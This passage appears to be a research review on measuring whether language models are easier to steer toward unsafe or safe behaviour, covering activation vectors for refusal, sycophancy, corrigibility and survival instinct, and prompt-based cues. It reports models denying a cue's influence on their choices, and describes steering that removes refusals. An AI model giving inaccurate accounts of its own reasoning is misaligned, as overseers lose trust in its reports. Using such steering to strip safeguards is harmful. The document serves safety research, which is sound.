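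Some studies record only which answer the model chose, so a score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. The usual correction adds half an answer to the count on each side. 50 trait answers out of 50 then give log-odds of 4.6, while 200 out of 200 give 6.0, so there is still a ceiling, and it depends on the number of questions. With 50 questions, going from 49 to 50 trait answers adds 1.12 to the log-odds, about 14 times as much as going from 25 to 26. One mislabelled question near the top could therefore outweigh a real change in the middle.

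The conversion also can't restore information the test never recorded. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* found in simulations that a ceiling shrank the difference between two groups toward zero in both raw and logit-transformed scores.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Log-odds are themselves a choice of scale. Psychologists have argued for decades about such choices when interpreting interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imagined memory experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and accuracy drops further in one condition. The larger drop seems to show that people forget faster in that condition.

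Loftus showed that the conclusion depends on how accuracy relates to the quality of the stored information. If the relationship is linear, the conclusion holds. If accuracy levels off as the information improves, forgetting in that condition may be faster, equally fast, or slower, depending on the exact curve. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped does not help, because such a curve is steep in some places and flat in others. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, likewise note that an ambiguous interaction may be two additive effects recorded by a nonlinear measure.

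An interaction is removable if it disappears under some monotone rescaling, one that keeps all the scores in the same order. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive, where the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h but about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70. They classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found only four that were clearly or apparently nonremovable.

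They also warn that log-odds have no special status, so patterns on other plausible scales are no less valid when two effects add up neatly in log-odds. Their objection applies only to claims about an underlying process. If refusals fall from 95 to 81 percent, users receive more harmful answers whichever scale is used. The choice of scale matters when someone infers from that fall that safety training left the model easier to push one way than the other.

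By this standard, almost any steering asymmetry measured from one baseline is removable. If subtracting the vector lowers the score and adding it raises the score, a scale that assigns 0 to the lowered score, 1 to the baseline and 2 to the raised score makes the two changes equal.

Larger experiments can sometimes rule out every such scale, but the nine corrigibility scores from Panickssery and colleagues do not. Suppose each step from the opposing prompt to no prompt to the favourable prompt is worth 2 units, and each step from subtracting the steering vector to not steering to adding the vector is worth 3. The nine totals (0 to 10) are then in the same order as the published averages (0.32 to 0.93). Steering is symmetric on this scale under all three prompts.

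The scale is strange, though, because it gives the gap between 0.53 and 0.59 three times the weight of the gap between 0.59 and 0.79. Nobody would choose it unless they already wanted a symmetric answer. It is more reasonable to restrict which scales are allowed and check which conclusions hold on all of them.

### Asymmetries that survive

One sensible restriction is that the scale should treat the two answers alike, so that swapping which answer counts as the trait only reverses the sign. Log-odds and raw points measured from 0.5 both do this. On any such scale, the rise from 0.53 to 0.59 is the same size as a fall from 0.47 to 0.41. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the corrigibility vector under the opposing prompt, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.32. Because that fall covers the whole range from 0.47 to 0.41, it is larger than the rise on every scale of this kind, at least for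 the average scores.

This works because the baseline was close to 0.5. When the baseline is exactly 0.5, the larger of two shifts in raw points is also the larger on any scale that treats the two answers symmetrically. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* contains many comparisons of this kind. In its triage dilemmas, 44 percent of the cases with a neutral baseline showed a significant asymmetry. For instance, Grok 4.1 Fast had no clear preference between saving men and saving women. Telling it that it identified as male changed nothing, but telling it that it identified as female made it favour women in 99 percent of cases.

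Other asymmetries remain under every monotone rescaling. The clearest examples are pushes that move the score the wrong way. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Rescaling can change the size of each effect but not its sign.

In a few of the results from Panickssery and colleagues, adding a vector lowered the behaviour it was meant to increase. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.60, with similar drops under both system prompts. Adding the refusal vector under a prompt favouring refusal lowered refusal from 0.95 to 0.92. An equal upward shift on every question can't lower the average, so scores on at least some questions must have fallen.

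These drops are small for a 50-question test, and the three sycophancy results share the same questions. The sycophancy reversal may also occur only with multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4 rated open-ended answers from the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the vector raised the average sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 1.26.

A move is also larger on every monotone scale if its range contains the range of the other move. Adding the survival-instinct vector under the opposing prompt raised the score from 0.26 to 0.54, and subtracting it under the favourable prompt lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.29, which is within that range. The upward move was therefore larger for survival instinct, but the downward move was larger for myopic reward, where the fall from 0.81 to 0.48 under the favourable prompt contains the rise from 0.49 to 0.66 without one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of direction,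 because each mixes two prompts, which may have changed how the individual questions were spread out.

A push with exactly zero effect would have zero effect on any scale, but data can rarely show that an effect is exactly zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore call interactions that depend on such a zero "borderline nonremovable". They single out conditions near a ceiling, where a test has little power to detect small changes.

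### Comparing the three measures

Besides raw points and log-odds, a researcher can report the share of headroom used, which is the distance the score moved divided by the distance available in that direction. The table applies all three measures to the equal pushes of 1.5 log-odds from a baseline of 0.95 and to the published refusal scores.

| Measure | Equal pushes from 0.95 (down, up) | Refusal (down, up) | When it misleads |
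|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 14, 4 | 22, 8 | Near either end, where it understates movement toward that end |
| Share of headroom used | 15%, 77% | 28%, 36% | Near either end, where it overstates movement toward that end |
| Log-odds | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.02, 0.55 | When calculated from an average over varied questions, or from scores close to 0 or 1 |

Share of headroom measures only how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the steering closed, and it overcorrects for a ceiling. For the equal pushes from 0.95, it makes the upward push appear five times as effective as the downward one.

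Log-odds are the best default of the three, preferably calculated for each question. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* also recommends log-odds for measuring how many cells survive a combination of drugs, and advises reporting a second scale when the right one is uncertain. For the steering data, one alternative is the probit scale, which uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic curve. On that scale, refusal moves 0.62 down and 0.31 up, and corrigibility moves 0.30 down and 0.78 up. The directions match those in log-odds, but the probit conversion starts from the same averages, so it can't recover information lost in averaging.

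Matching the baselines is a stronger remedy than changing the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest adjusting a memory experiment until every group starts at the same level of recall. A steering researcher could instead select questions on which the unsteered model gives each answer a probability near 0.5, averaged over both orders of the options. All three measures then give the same result for which direction moved further, and the questions have similar starting points. However, a model that gives the safe answer 98 percent of the time may have only a handful of such questions, and steering may affect them differently from the questions the model answers with confidence.

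## Steering both ways with activation vectors

Even with a suitable scale and matched baselines, an experiment can produce an asymmetry that isn't in the model, for instance by pushing harder in one direction than in the other. Raj's study of how far steering can go is a useful example because it avoids some of these problems and has others. It covers four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AIs. It uses contrastive activation addition, which is Panickssery and colleagues' name for steering with a difference-of-means vector.

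### Building, choosing and testing the vector

Raj divides the questions for each behaviour into three groups, using the first to build the steering vector, the second to choose where and how strongly to apply it, and the third to test the result. For corrigibility, the groups have 204, 68 and 68 questions. The split matters because the best of many settings scores well partly by luck, and only fresh questions can show how much.

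To choose a layer, Raj first adds and subtracts the vector at strength 1 in each layer and finds the one where the two scores differ most. Raj then tries nine strengths, from −2 to 2, in the nine layers centred on that one, and keeps the layer with the largest combined effect (the largest rise plus the largest fall). The chosen layers lie a third to halfway through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5.

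Stronger steering usually moves the trait further but also damages the model, so Raj sets a limit on the damage. Three tests measure it: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Write $B(\alpha)$ for the average probability of the trait answer at strength $\alpha$, and $d$ for the direction, 1 for up and −1 for down. For each capability test $k$, $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy. The rule picks the strength

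$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; d\,[B(\alpha)-B(0)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ must have the same sign as $d$ or be zero, and the permitted loss $\varepsilon$ is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no strength both helps and stays within the limit, the rule leaves the model unsteered.

Raj then tested these choices on new questions. The average gain was almost the same on the test questions (0.124) as on the questions used to choose the settings (0.125). The capability limits held up less well. With a 1-point limit, the rule left the model unsteered in 32 of 56 cases (four models, seven behaviours and two directions). Of the 24 steered cases, only 9 both moved the trait and stayed within the limit on new questions. The figures were 40 of 55 with a 3-point limit and 43 of 56 with a 5-point limit.

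A setting can fail the 1-point limit even when steering leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5 percent of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy still reaches down to about −1.1 points, which is past the limit. Raj likewise warns that the low success rate at 1 point may partly reflect statistical uncertainty.

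### Control vectors

A vector could change a model's answers merely by disturbing it. To check for this, Raj compared each of the 109 distinct settings with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each kind:

- random vectors of the same length as the real one;
- vectors built from the same pairs of answers, but with the trait answer and its opposite swapped at random in each pair;
- random vectors scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector does.

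The real vectors moved scores by 0.124 on average in the intended direction. The average shift for each kind of control in each model was between −0.011 and 0.014. The effect therefore depends on the learned direction, not just the size of the disturbance.

Despite those averages, at least one of the 20 vectors with swapped answers matched or outperformed the real one in 27.5 percent of settings. This is probably because random swaps rarely cancel out exactly, so some of these vectors still point partly along the trait, in one direction or the other.

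The averages also combine upward and downward steering, which is a problem for studying asymmetry. Suppose a random vector damages a model and lowers a high corrigibility score by 0.05 whether the researcher adds or subtracts it. That counts as a gain of 0.05 when steering down and −0.05 when steering up, so the average is zero. But the same damage would make real steering look stronger downward and weaker upward, so a study of asymmetry should report its controls separately for each direction.

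Steering with a vector for one trait can also change another trait. Raj found that the angle between the two vectors only weakly predicts this side effect (a rank correlation of 0.29). *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that side effects on safety roughly reverse when the steering changes sign.

### Errors that create a false asymmetry

It is a mistake to choose the steering layer by its effect in only one direction. Suppose steering at layer 12 can lower a score by 0.30 or raise it by 0.05, while steering at layer 15 can move it by 0.15 either way. A researcher who wants the largest fall will choose layer 12 and report a six-to-one asymmetry. Raj's rule considers both directions but would also choose layer 12, because its effects total 0.35, compared with 0.30 for layer 15. A rule that compared layers by their weaker direction would choose layer 15, but it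 would favour symmetric results. It is safer to report both directions at several layers and check whether the asymmetry persists.

Unequal strengths are another source of error. Raj's rule chooses the strength separately for each direction, which makes sense when the goal is to find how far the model can be steered each way. But suppose subtracting a vector stays within the capability limit up to strength 2, while adding it does so only up to 0.5. Subtraction is then tested at four times the strength of addition, so the comparison would show an asymmetry even in a model that responds equally to both at equal strength.

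A researcher can match the strengths by using the largest one that stays within the limit in both directions, but plotting the response at every strength is better. Raj measured all nine strengths for every model and behaviour, so the same data could provide a matched comparison. Comparing different layers or models also requires dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations there, because a vector of the same length has less effect where activations are larger.

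The third error is to count damaged text as a change in the trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and had another model rate the written answers from 0 to 100. Under steering, coherence averaged 49 and relevance to the question averaged 44, compared with about 88 and 80 when they prompted the model to show the behaviour instead. If a steered model responds to a dangerous request with nonsense, a judge could easily record that it didn't refuse, even though it gave no help.

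*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by rating coherence separately from the trait. It uses the steering strength that has the greatest effect while keeping at least 90 percent of the unsteered model's coherence. A study of asymmetry would need to apply the same minimum in both directions.

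### A case where the safe direction was easier

Raj found that sycophancy falls more readily than it rises, so safety-trained models are not always easier to move in the unsafe direction. In an additional experiment, Raj built separate sycophancy vectors from questions about natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, and from questions about politics. The table shows how far each vector moved sycophancy on new questions about its own subject. A minus sign means the score moved opposite to the intended direction.

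| Model | NLP: fall | NLP: rise | Politics: fall | Politics: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.132 | −0.012 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.264 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Mistral | 0.037 | 0.017 | −0.017 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.017 |

Sycophancy moved further in the safe direction in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Mistral on politics, where steering had no clear effect in either direction. The largest gap was in Llama 3.1 on NLP questions, where steering lowered the score by 0.264 but raised it by only 0.023.

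Whether a ceiling explains that gap depends on the baseline, which Raj does not report for this case. The two changes only place it between 0.264 and 0.977. If the baseline was about 0.975, equal and opposite shifts in log-odds would produce both changes. That would support the ceiling account, which predicts that the asymmetry reverses in a model that starts near the unsafe end. If the baseline was 0.8, the fall would be 1.24 in log-odds and the rise only 0.15, so a ceiling would leave most of the asymmetry unexplained.

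Two other problems make the case hard to interpret. The figures are log-odds of averages, which can mislead when the questions vary. Raj chose the steering strengths separately for each direction, so the downward push may simply have been stronger.

Steering affected hallucination more evenly in both directions. Raj tested the hallucination vectors on 150 questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. In Llama 3.1, hallucination fell by 0.042 with downward steering and rose by 0.037 with upward steering. Llama 2 and Mistral also shifted by fairly similar amounts in each direction. In Qwen2.5, upward steering raised hallucination by 0.037, but downward steering had no clear effect.

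### What happens in written answers

Multiple-choice scores measure a preference between two prepared answers, so for a final check Raj had the models write their own. Each model answered 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, using the steering strengths chosen under the 3-point limit. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each answer from 0 to 4 with no information about which model had written it or how Raj had steered that model.

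| Behaviour | Steered down | Baseline | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved as intended, and again it moved further in the safe direction. The baseline average was 2.29, which is 1.71 points below the maximum of 4, but upward steering raised it by only 0.48. A ceiling is therefore not an obvious explanation for the asymmetry, although many individual answers could already have scored 4 at baseline.

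Refusal looks more like the asymmetry that usually concerns safety researchers. Steering down lowered refusal by 0.37, but steering up also lowered it, by 0.11, which a ceiling effect can't explain. The smaller drop could be noise, since it comes from only 24 prompts and Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

In one example, which Raj picked for its contrast, someone asks Llama 3.1 how to avoid paying taxes. The unsteered model refuses, and so does the model steered toward refusal. With the vector subtracted, the model first declines and then gives tips such as maximising deductions. Some of the measured loss of refusal may therefore come from partial refusals, which a judge has to decide how to score.

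Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, which suggests that steering disrupted the models and caused more mistakes in general. The same settings damaged abilities outside the three protected tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially under stronger steering.

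Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 answers when Raj steered it away from refusal, and 5 of 24 when Raj steered it toward hallucination. Raj removed those prompts from all three conditions, which keeps the comparison fair in that every condition uses the same prompts. But for each behaviour the failures occurred in only one direction, so removing them could hide an asymmetry in how much damage steering does.

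### Questions that move the wrong way

An average can also hide individual questions on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan and colleagues calculated steerability (the slope of the logit difference as strength increases) separately for each question in 40 sets, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Many questions, which they call "anti-steerable", had negative slopes, meaning that adding the vector made the trait answer less likely.

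Their measure would reveal asymmetry if it fitted separate lines to the negative and positive steering strengths. Suppose the average logit difference is 3 without steering, falls to 0 at strength −1.5 and rises to 3.6 at strength 1.5, changing linearly on each side of zero. A single line has a slope of 1.2, the same as for a trait whose logit difference moves by 1.8 in each direction. Separate lines have slopes of 2.0 for negative strengths and 0.4 for positive strengths. The logit difference has no upper limit, so this gap would not be a ceiling effect of the scale.

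Part of the variation between questions comes from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues found that some vectors work better when the trait answer is A, and others when it is B. One of the corrigibility sets favoured B, while a set on self-awareness favoured A. The bias is in how far steering moves the answer, not in which letter the model prefers before steering. Balancing the letters while building the vector did not remove this bias.

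Such a bias can exaggerate an asymmetry. If every question starts with a logit difference of 3, the average probability of the trait answer is 95.3 percent. Adding a vector that raises the logit difference by 1 increases this probability by 2.9 points, and subtracting the vector reduces it by 7.2 points. If the vector also favours the letter B, adding it might raise the logit difference by 2.5 when the trait answer is B and lower it by 0.5 when the trait answer is A. The average logit shift is still 1 in each direction, but adding the vector now increases the average probability by only 0.7 points, while subtracting it reduces the probability by 15.6 points.

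The letter bias raises the ratio from about 2.4 to about 21 and makes half the questions anti-steerable, although steering works as intended on average. Anything else that makes some questions respond more than others can have a similar effect on a model that starts near the ceiling.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) devised a direct test for this problem. They build a vector with one assignment of letters to answers, then reassign the letters and apply the same vector. If the vector captures the meaning, it should still steer the model toward the same answer. On NormBank, a collection of questions about social norms, it instead tended to steer the model toward the letters originally assigned to the target answers. On another set of questions, about social behaviour, the vectors mostly steered by meaning. Researchers therefore have to run this test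 on each set of questions.

Tan and colleagues also found that steerability depends more on the question set than on the model. If Llama 2 was easy to steer on a set, Qwen usually was too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the two models differ in size, design and training. A small safe-direction effect on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence about what post-training did to the model. Repeating the test on a second, independently written set would help show whether the small effect comes from the questions or from post-training.

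### What makes a steering vector unreliable

Later work has looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 sets of questions on Llama 2 7B. Adding the vector moved about a third of answers the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across the sets.

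Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the activation differences averaged to make the vector point in similar directions. If they point in many directions, the average represents few of them well. Steering also works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer are well separated along the vector. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

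Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 sets of questions. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the denominator adds up how much the activations vary within each of the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76. They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the trait. There, a high ratio went with a vector that pointed close to that direction, which suggests that noisy vectors fail because they point partly at something else.

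Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples correlated with steering success at only −0.05. This could be because their measure does not divide the separation by the variation within each group, or because they judged written answers, while the other two studies used logits from multiple-choice questions. Until someone applies both measures to the same written answers, a high ratio of separation to variation is better evidence about multiple-choice steering than about what a model will write.

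None of these predictors shows which direction will be easier to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai use the single slope for both directions, and Braun and colleagues count wrong-way answers only when adding the vector. A poorly chosen vector should weaken steering in both directions, so it alone is not a reason to expect asymmetry. But it makes any asymmetry harder to interpret, because the vector may be changing something other than the trait.

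Repeating the experiment with a different vector for the same trait can help identify the source of an asymmetry. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven styles of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions), yet they steered about equally well on average. If an asymmetry appears with only one vector, it probably comes from that vector rather than the trait.

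### Adding a fixed amount or setting a level

All the methods so far add a fixed vector regardless of how much of the trait is already present. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) shows why this matters. Without steering, Llama 3 8B refuses to help create a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) but gives advice on a career change. Adding the refusal vector at strength 1 makes it refuse both requests, so only the career answer changes.

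Bigelow and colleagues' formula has the same property, since its shift in log-odds does not depend on the prompt.

One alternative is to set the component of the activations along the trait direction to zero. But zero is an arbitrary point in activation space and need not mean that the trait is absent. Marshall and colleagues found that this method produced gibberish in one model of an unusual design.

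Affine steering chooses a meaningful zero point instead. Let $r^{+}$ be the average activation when the behaviour is present, $r^{-}$ the average when it is absent, and $r = r^{+} - r^{-}$. The position of an activation $x$ along this direction is

$$c = \frac{r \cdot (x - r^{-})}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

On this scale, the average activation without the behaviour is at 0 and the average with it is at 1. To move any activation to a chosen level $\alpha$, the researcher adds whatever is missing:

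$$x' = x + (\alpha - c)\,r$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 should then turn refusal off for every prompt, and setting it to 1 should turn it on. Llama 3 8B answered both the career question and the botnet request at $\alpha = 0$ and refused both at $\alpha = 1$. Control was imperfect, and values of −0.5 and 1.5 worked better across many prompts. Across the ten models that Marshall and colleagues tested, affine steering generally gave more consistent control than adding a fixed vector, though for some models no method gave full control.

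Equal pushes in opposite directions can also differ in where they land on the affine scale. Suppose a safety-trained model's activations for some trait are usually at 0.9. Subtracting $r$ moves them to −0.1, close to the average without the trait. Adding $r$ moves them to 1.9, well beyond the average with it. The upward push may have little effect because it moves the activations into a region the model rarely uses, where later layers might not respond normally. This limit comes from the model's activations, and it can occur even if the test questions leave plenty of room for a higher score.

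Affine steering also pushes unequally in the two directions. From a starting level of 0.9, it moves the activations down by 0.9 to reach level 0 but up by only 0.1 to reach level 1. However, it lets a researcher set several prompts to the same levels and compare the answers. If prompts that start at different levels give similar scores once set to the same level, the starting point accounts for much of the asymmetry. If the scores still differ, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in parts of the activations that the vector doesn't capture.

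*MidSteer* (2026) generalizes affine steering, and Herbster and colleagues use a related idea to defend models against malicious instructions. One of their methods changes only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a threshold, moving those activations to a chosen level on the honest side. This damages the model's other abilities less than adding a fixed vector to every token, but it would be a poor way to measure asymmetry because it barely changes the activations of a model that is already honest.

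Their experiments do show that steering in the safe direction can have a large effect when the model has room to improve. They told Llama 3.3 70B to deflect questions about its own mistakes, which lowered its honesty, and then steered it back toward honesty. At the best settings, all three of their methods raised honesty substantially, to between about 62 and 77 out of 100. They did not run a matched test in the dishonest direction, so the result can't show whether the model is easier to steer toward honesty or away from it.

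## Steering both ways with prompts

Researchers can also test for asymmetry fairly directly with prompts, by giving a model an instruction and then its opposite while changing nothing else. Such experiments have found asymmetries that a ceiling can't explain, including some where prompts shift the model more in the safer direction.

### Off-centre baselines and resistance

Miehling and colleagues measured how far prompts could shift six small post-trained models, two each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. They used 32 "persona dimensions", such as agreeableness and political liberalism, from Perez and colleagues' collection of model-written questions. The prompt told the model to follow one or more principles that expressed a trait or its opposite. For instance, one principle used to make a model less agreeable was "I like pushing people around". The researchers then asked the model whether it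 would say a new statement, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

From the answers they estimated a distribution $p$ for how likely the model is to show the trait, and the distributions that would result if every answer favoured the trait ($\hat p^{+}$) or its opposite ($\hat p^{-}$). They measured the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance $W$, the average distance probability has to move to turn one into the other. Steering capacity is the distance from the baseline $p$ to an extreme, so it is $W(p,\hat p^{+})$ upward and $W(p,\hat p^{-})$ downward.

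If $p_k^{+}$ is the distribution after steering upward with $k$ principles, the upward steerability index is

$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p,\hat p^{+}) - W(p_k^{+},\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

The numerator is how much closer steering brought the model to the top of the scale, and the denominator is the length of the whole scale. The downward index has the same form, with the bottom of the scale in place of the top.

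Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to steering capacity. But they divide by the whole scale, so the index is close to a change in raw points, and a high baseline limits it in the same way. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had a baseline of 0.990 for agreeableness. If we treat the ends of the scale as 0 and 1, even perfect upward steering would give an index of only 0.01, while downward steering could reach 0.99. For a trait with a baseline near 0.5, an index of 0.01 would mean that steering had almost no effect.

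With one principle in the prompt, all six models moved more when steered away from the personality traits than when steered toward them. Llama 3 8B had an index of 0.66 downward and 0.20 upward, and Phi-3-mini had 0.35 downward and 0.10 upward. On ethics, Llama 3 8B moved almost equally in both directions, with an index of 0.42 upward and, judging from the published averages, about 0.43 downward.

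The benchmark's liberal and conservative political dimensions help separate the effect of a model's baseline from its resistance to steering. The table compares the published indices with the room to move in each direction, calculated from the average of the two baselines.

| Model | Room up | Index up | Room down | Index down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
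| Granite 7B | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Granite 13B | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

Llama 3.1 moved about three times as far down as up, but it also had about three times as much room below. Steering covered two-thirds of the available distance both ways, so the baseline could account for the whole asymmetry. Granite 13B had just as much room below and barely used it. That is the second effect Miehling and colleagues describe, resistance that remains when there is room to move. (Shares of the available distance overcorrect for a ceiling, so the match in Llama 3.1 is only rough evidence of symmetry.)

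"Down" in this benchmark means away from the named trait, which is not always the unsafe direction. For example, one trait is a desire not to have one's memory erased. Llama 3 8B starts at 0.957 on it, so the ceiling limits movement up, the direction that safety researchers worry about.

More principles generally produced more steering, but Phi-3-medium was especially erratic. Miehling and colleagues suggest that safety measures may contribute to this inconsistency. A long list of principles resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, and a model with defences against such attacks might resist the list too.

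A yes-or-no test can also reach its ceiling while the model's behaviour still has room to change. Llama 3 8B scored 0.978 for agreeableness at baseline. When the researchers asked it an open-ended question about whether it often starts arguments, GPT-4o rated its answer as more agreeable with three friendly principles in the prompt than with one or two. This comparison used only one question and one judge, so it only illustrates the point.

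### One cue pointed both ways

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, by Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, uses a design better suited to measuring asymmetry. Each test has three versions of a question: one with no cue, one with a cue toward option A, and one with a cue toward option B. The two cues differ only in which option they name. A cue might be a user's stated preference, a survey result, an emotional appeal, or three worked examples favouring one side.

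The researchers tested five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, mostly with and without reasoning. They used three sets of questions:

- triage dilemmas, in which the model chooses which of two groups of people to save;
- BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, with the "unknown" answer removed;
- DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices.

Steerability toward an option $d$ is the change in log-odds that the cue produces. If $f_0$ is the share of answers choosing $d$ with no cue and $f_d$ is the share with a cue toward $d$, then

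$$s(d) = \ln\frac{f_d}{1-f_d} - \ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}$$

In the paper's worked example, a model saves the young in 60 percent of cases at baseline. A cue toward the young raises this to 80 percent, and a cue toward the old lowers it to 55 percent. Steerability toward the young is $\ln(0.80/0.20) - \ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98$. Toward the old, it is $\ln(0.45/0.55) - \ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.20$. The model is about five times as steerable toward the young. A ceiling can't explain this difference, because the 60 percent baseline is far from both 0 and 100 percent.

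The asymmetry is 0.78, the difference between these two numbers. It is also twice the gap, in log-odds, between the baseline and the midpoint of the two steered results. An off-centre baseline can therefore create an asymmetry even in log-odds. Suppose the cues are so strong that they bring the model to 20 or 80 percent wherever it starts. From a baseline of 70 percent, the model would appear much easier to push down than up, although the cues work equally well. This is another reason to prefer cases that start near 50 percent.

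### Asymmetry from a neutral start

Blandfort and colleagues called a baseline neutral if a statistical test could not distinguish it from 50 percent. Significant asymmetry was common on two of the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Neutral conditions | Asymmetric | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 135 | 44.4% | 43.0% |
| BBQ | 28 | 39.3% | 28.6% |
| DailyDilemmas | 147 | 8.8% | 3.4% |

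The BBQ figure is imprecise because it comes from only 28 conditions. The 95 percent interval runs from about 24 to 58 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the conditions share models and questions. The design of DailyDilemmas may partly explain its low rate. The cues named values, such as honesty, that did not appear in the options, and a "neutral" baseline is harder to define there.

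An average can be neutral even when each question is near a ceiling. In the triage dilemmas, models saved the larger group 82 percent of the time without reasoning and 97 percent of the time with it. So a 50 percent baseline for saving the young over the old is mostly an average of near-certain choices in both directions. Each group was the larger one equally often. If only group size matters at baseline, the near-certain choices balance out, and equal pushes in log-odds toward either group would still move the average by equal amounts.

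Blandfort and colleagues also found that, across 1,498 conditions, the strength of a model's initial preference explained at most 17 percent of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. In triage, models tended to be easier to push toward the option they already preferred (a correlation of 0.26), but on BBQ and DailyDilemmas they tended to be easier to push away from it (−0.37 and −0.36), as one would expect if the cues partly override the initial preference.

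Two cues with matching words may still differ in strength. A model could assign a higher probability to a user wanting to save the poor than to a user wanting to save the rich, so the first request could affect its answers more. With a steering vector, a researcher can at least add and subtract the same amount, but prompts have no comparable unit. The asymmetry between two cues therefore depends on both how easily the model's answers shift in each direction and how persuasive each cue is to the model.

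Refusals can also distort the comparison, because the researchers discarded invalid answers, most of which were refusals. Invalid answers were rare overall, but when Qwen3 with reasoning was given worked examples that favoured the rich, 61 percent of its answers were invalid, compared with 15 percent when the examples favoured the poor.

### Cues that backfire, and a stereotype that weakens easily

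Some cues backfired, moving the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. In triage, 17.7 percent of the statistically significant effects backfired, compared with 10.5 percent on BBQ and only 0.2 percent on DailyDilemmas. The rate was highest for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, at about three-quarters of its significant effects on both triage and BBQ, while DeepSeek's almost never backfired.

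For example, GPT-5.2 saved the young in 57 percent of cases at baseline. The figure rose to 90 percent when the user preferred the young, but it also rose to 70 percent when the user preferred the old. Because it rose in both cases, no change of scale would remove the asymmetry. The same pattern appeared in all ten rewordings the researchers tried.

The models' written reasoning suggests that overcorrecting for bias is one cause of backfires. In triage, models that moved against a cue often objected to discrimination or bias. When Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek about the cue afterwards, the models identified it but denied that it had affected their choice in 78 percent of backfires. A model's own account is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt has steered it.

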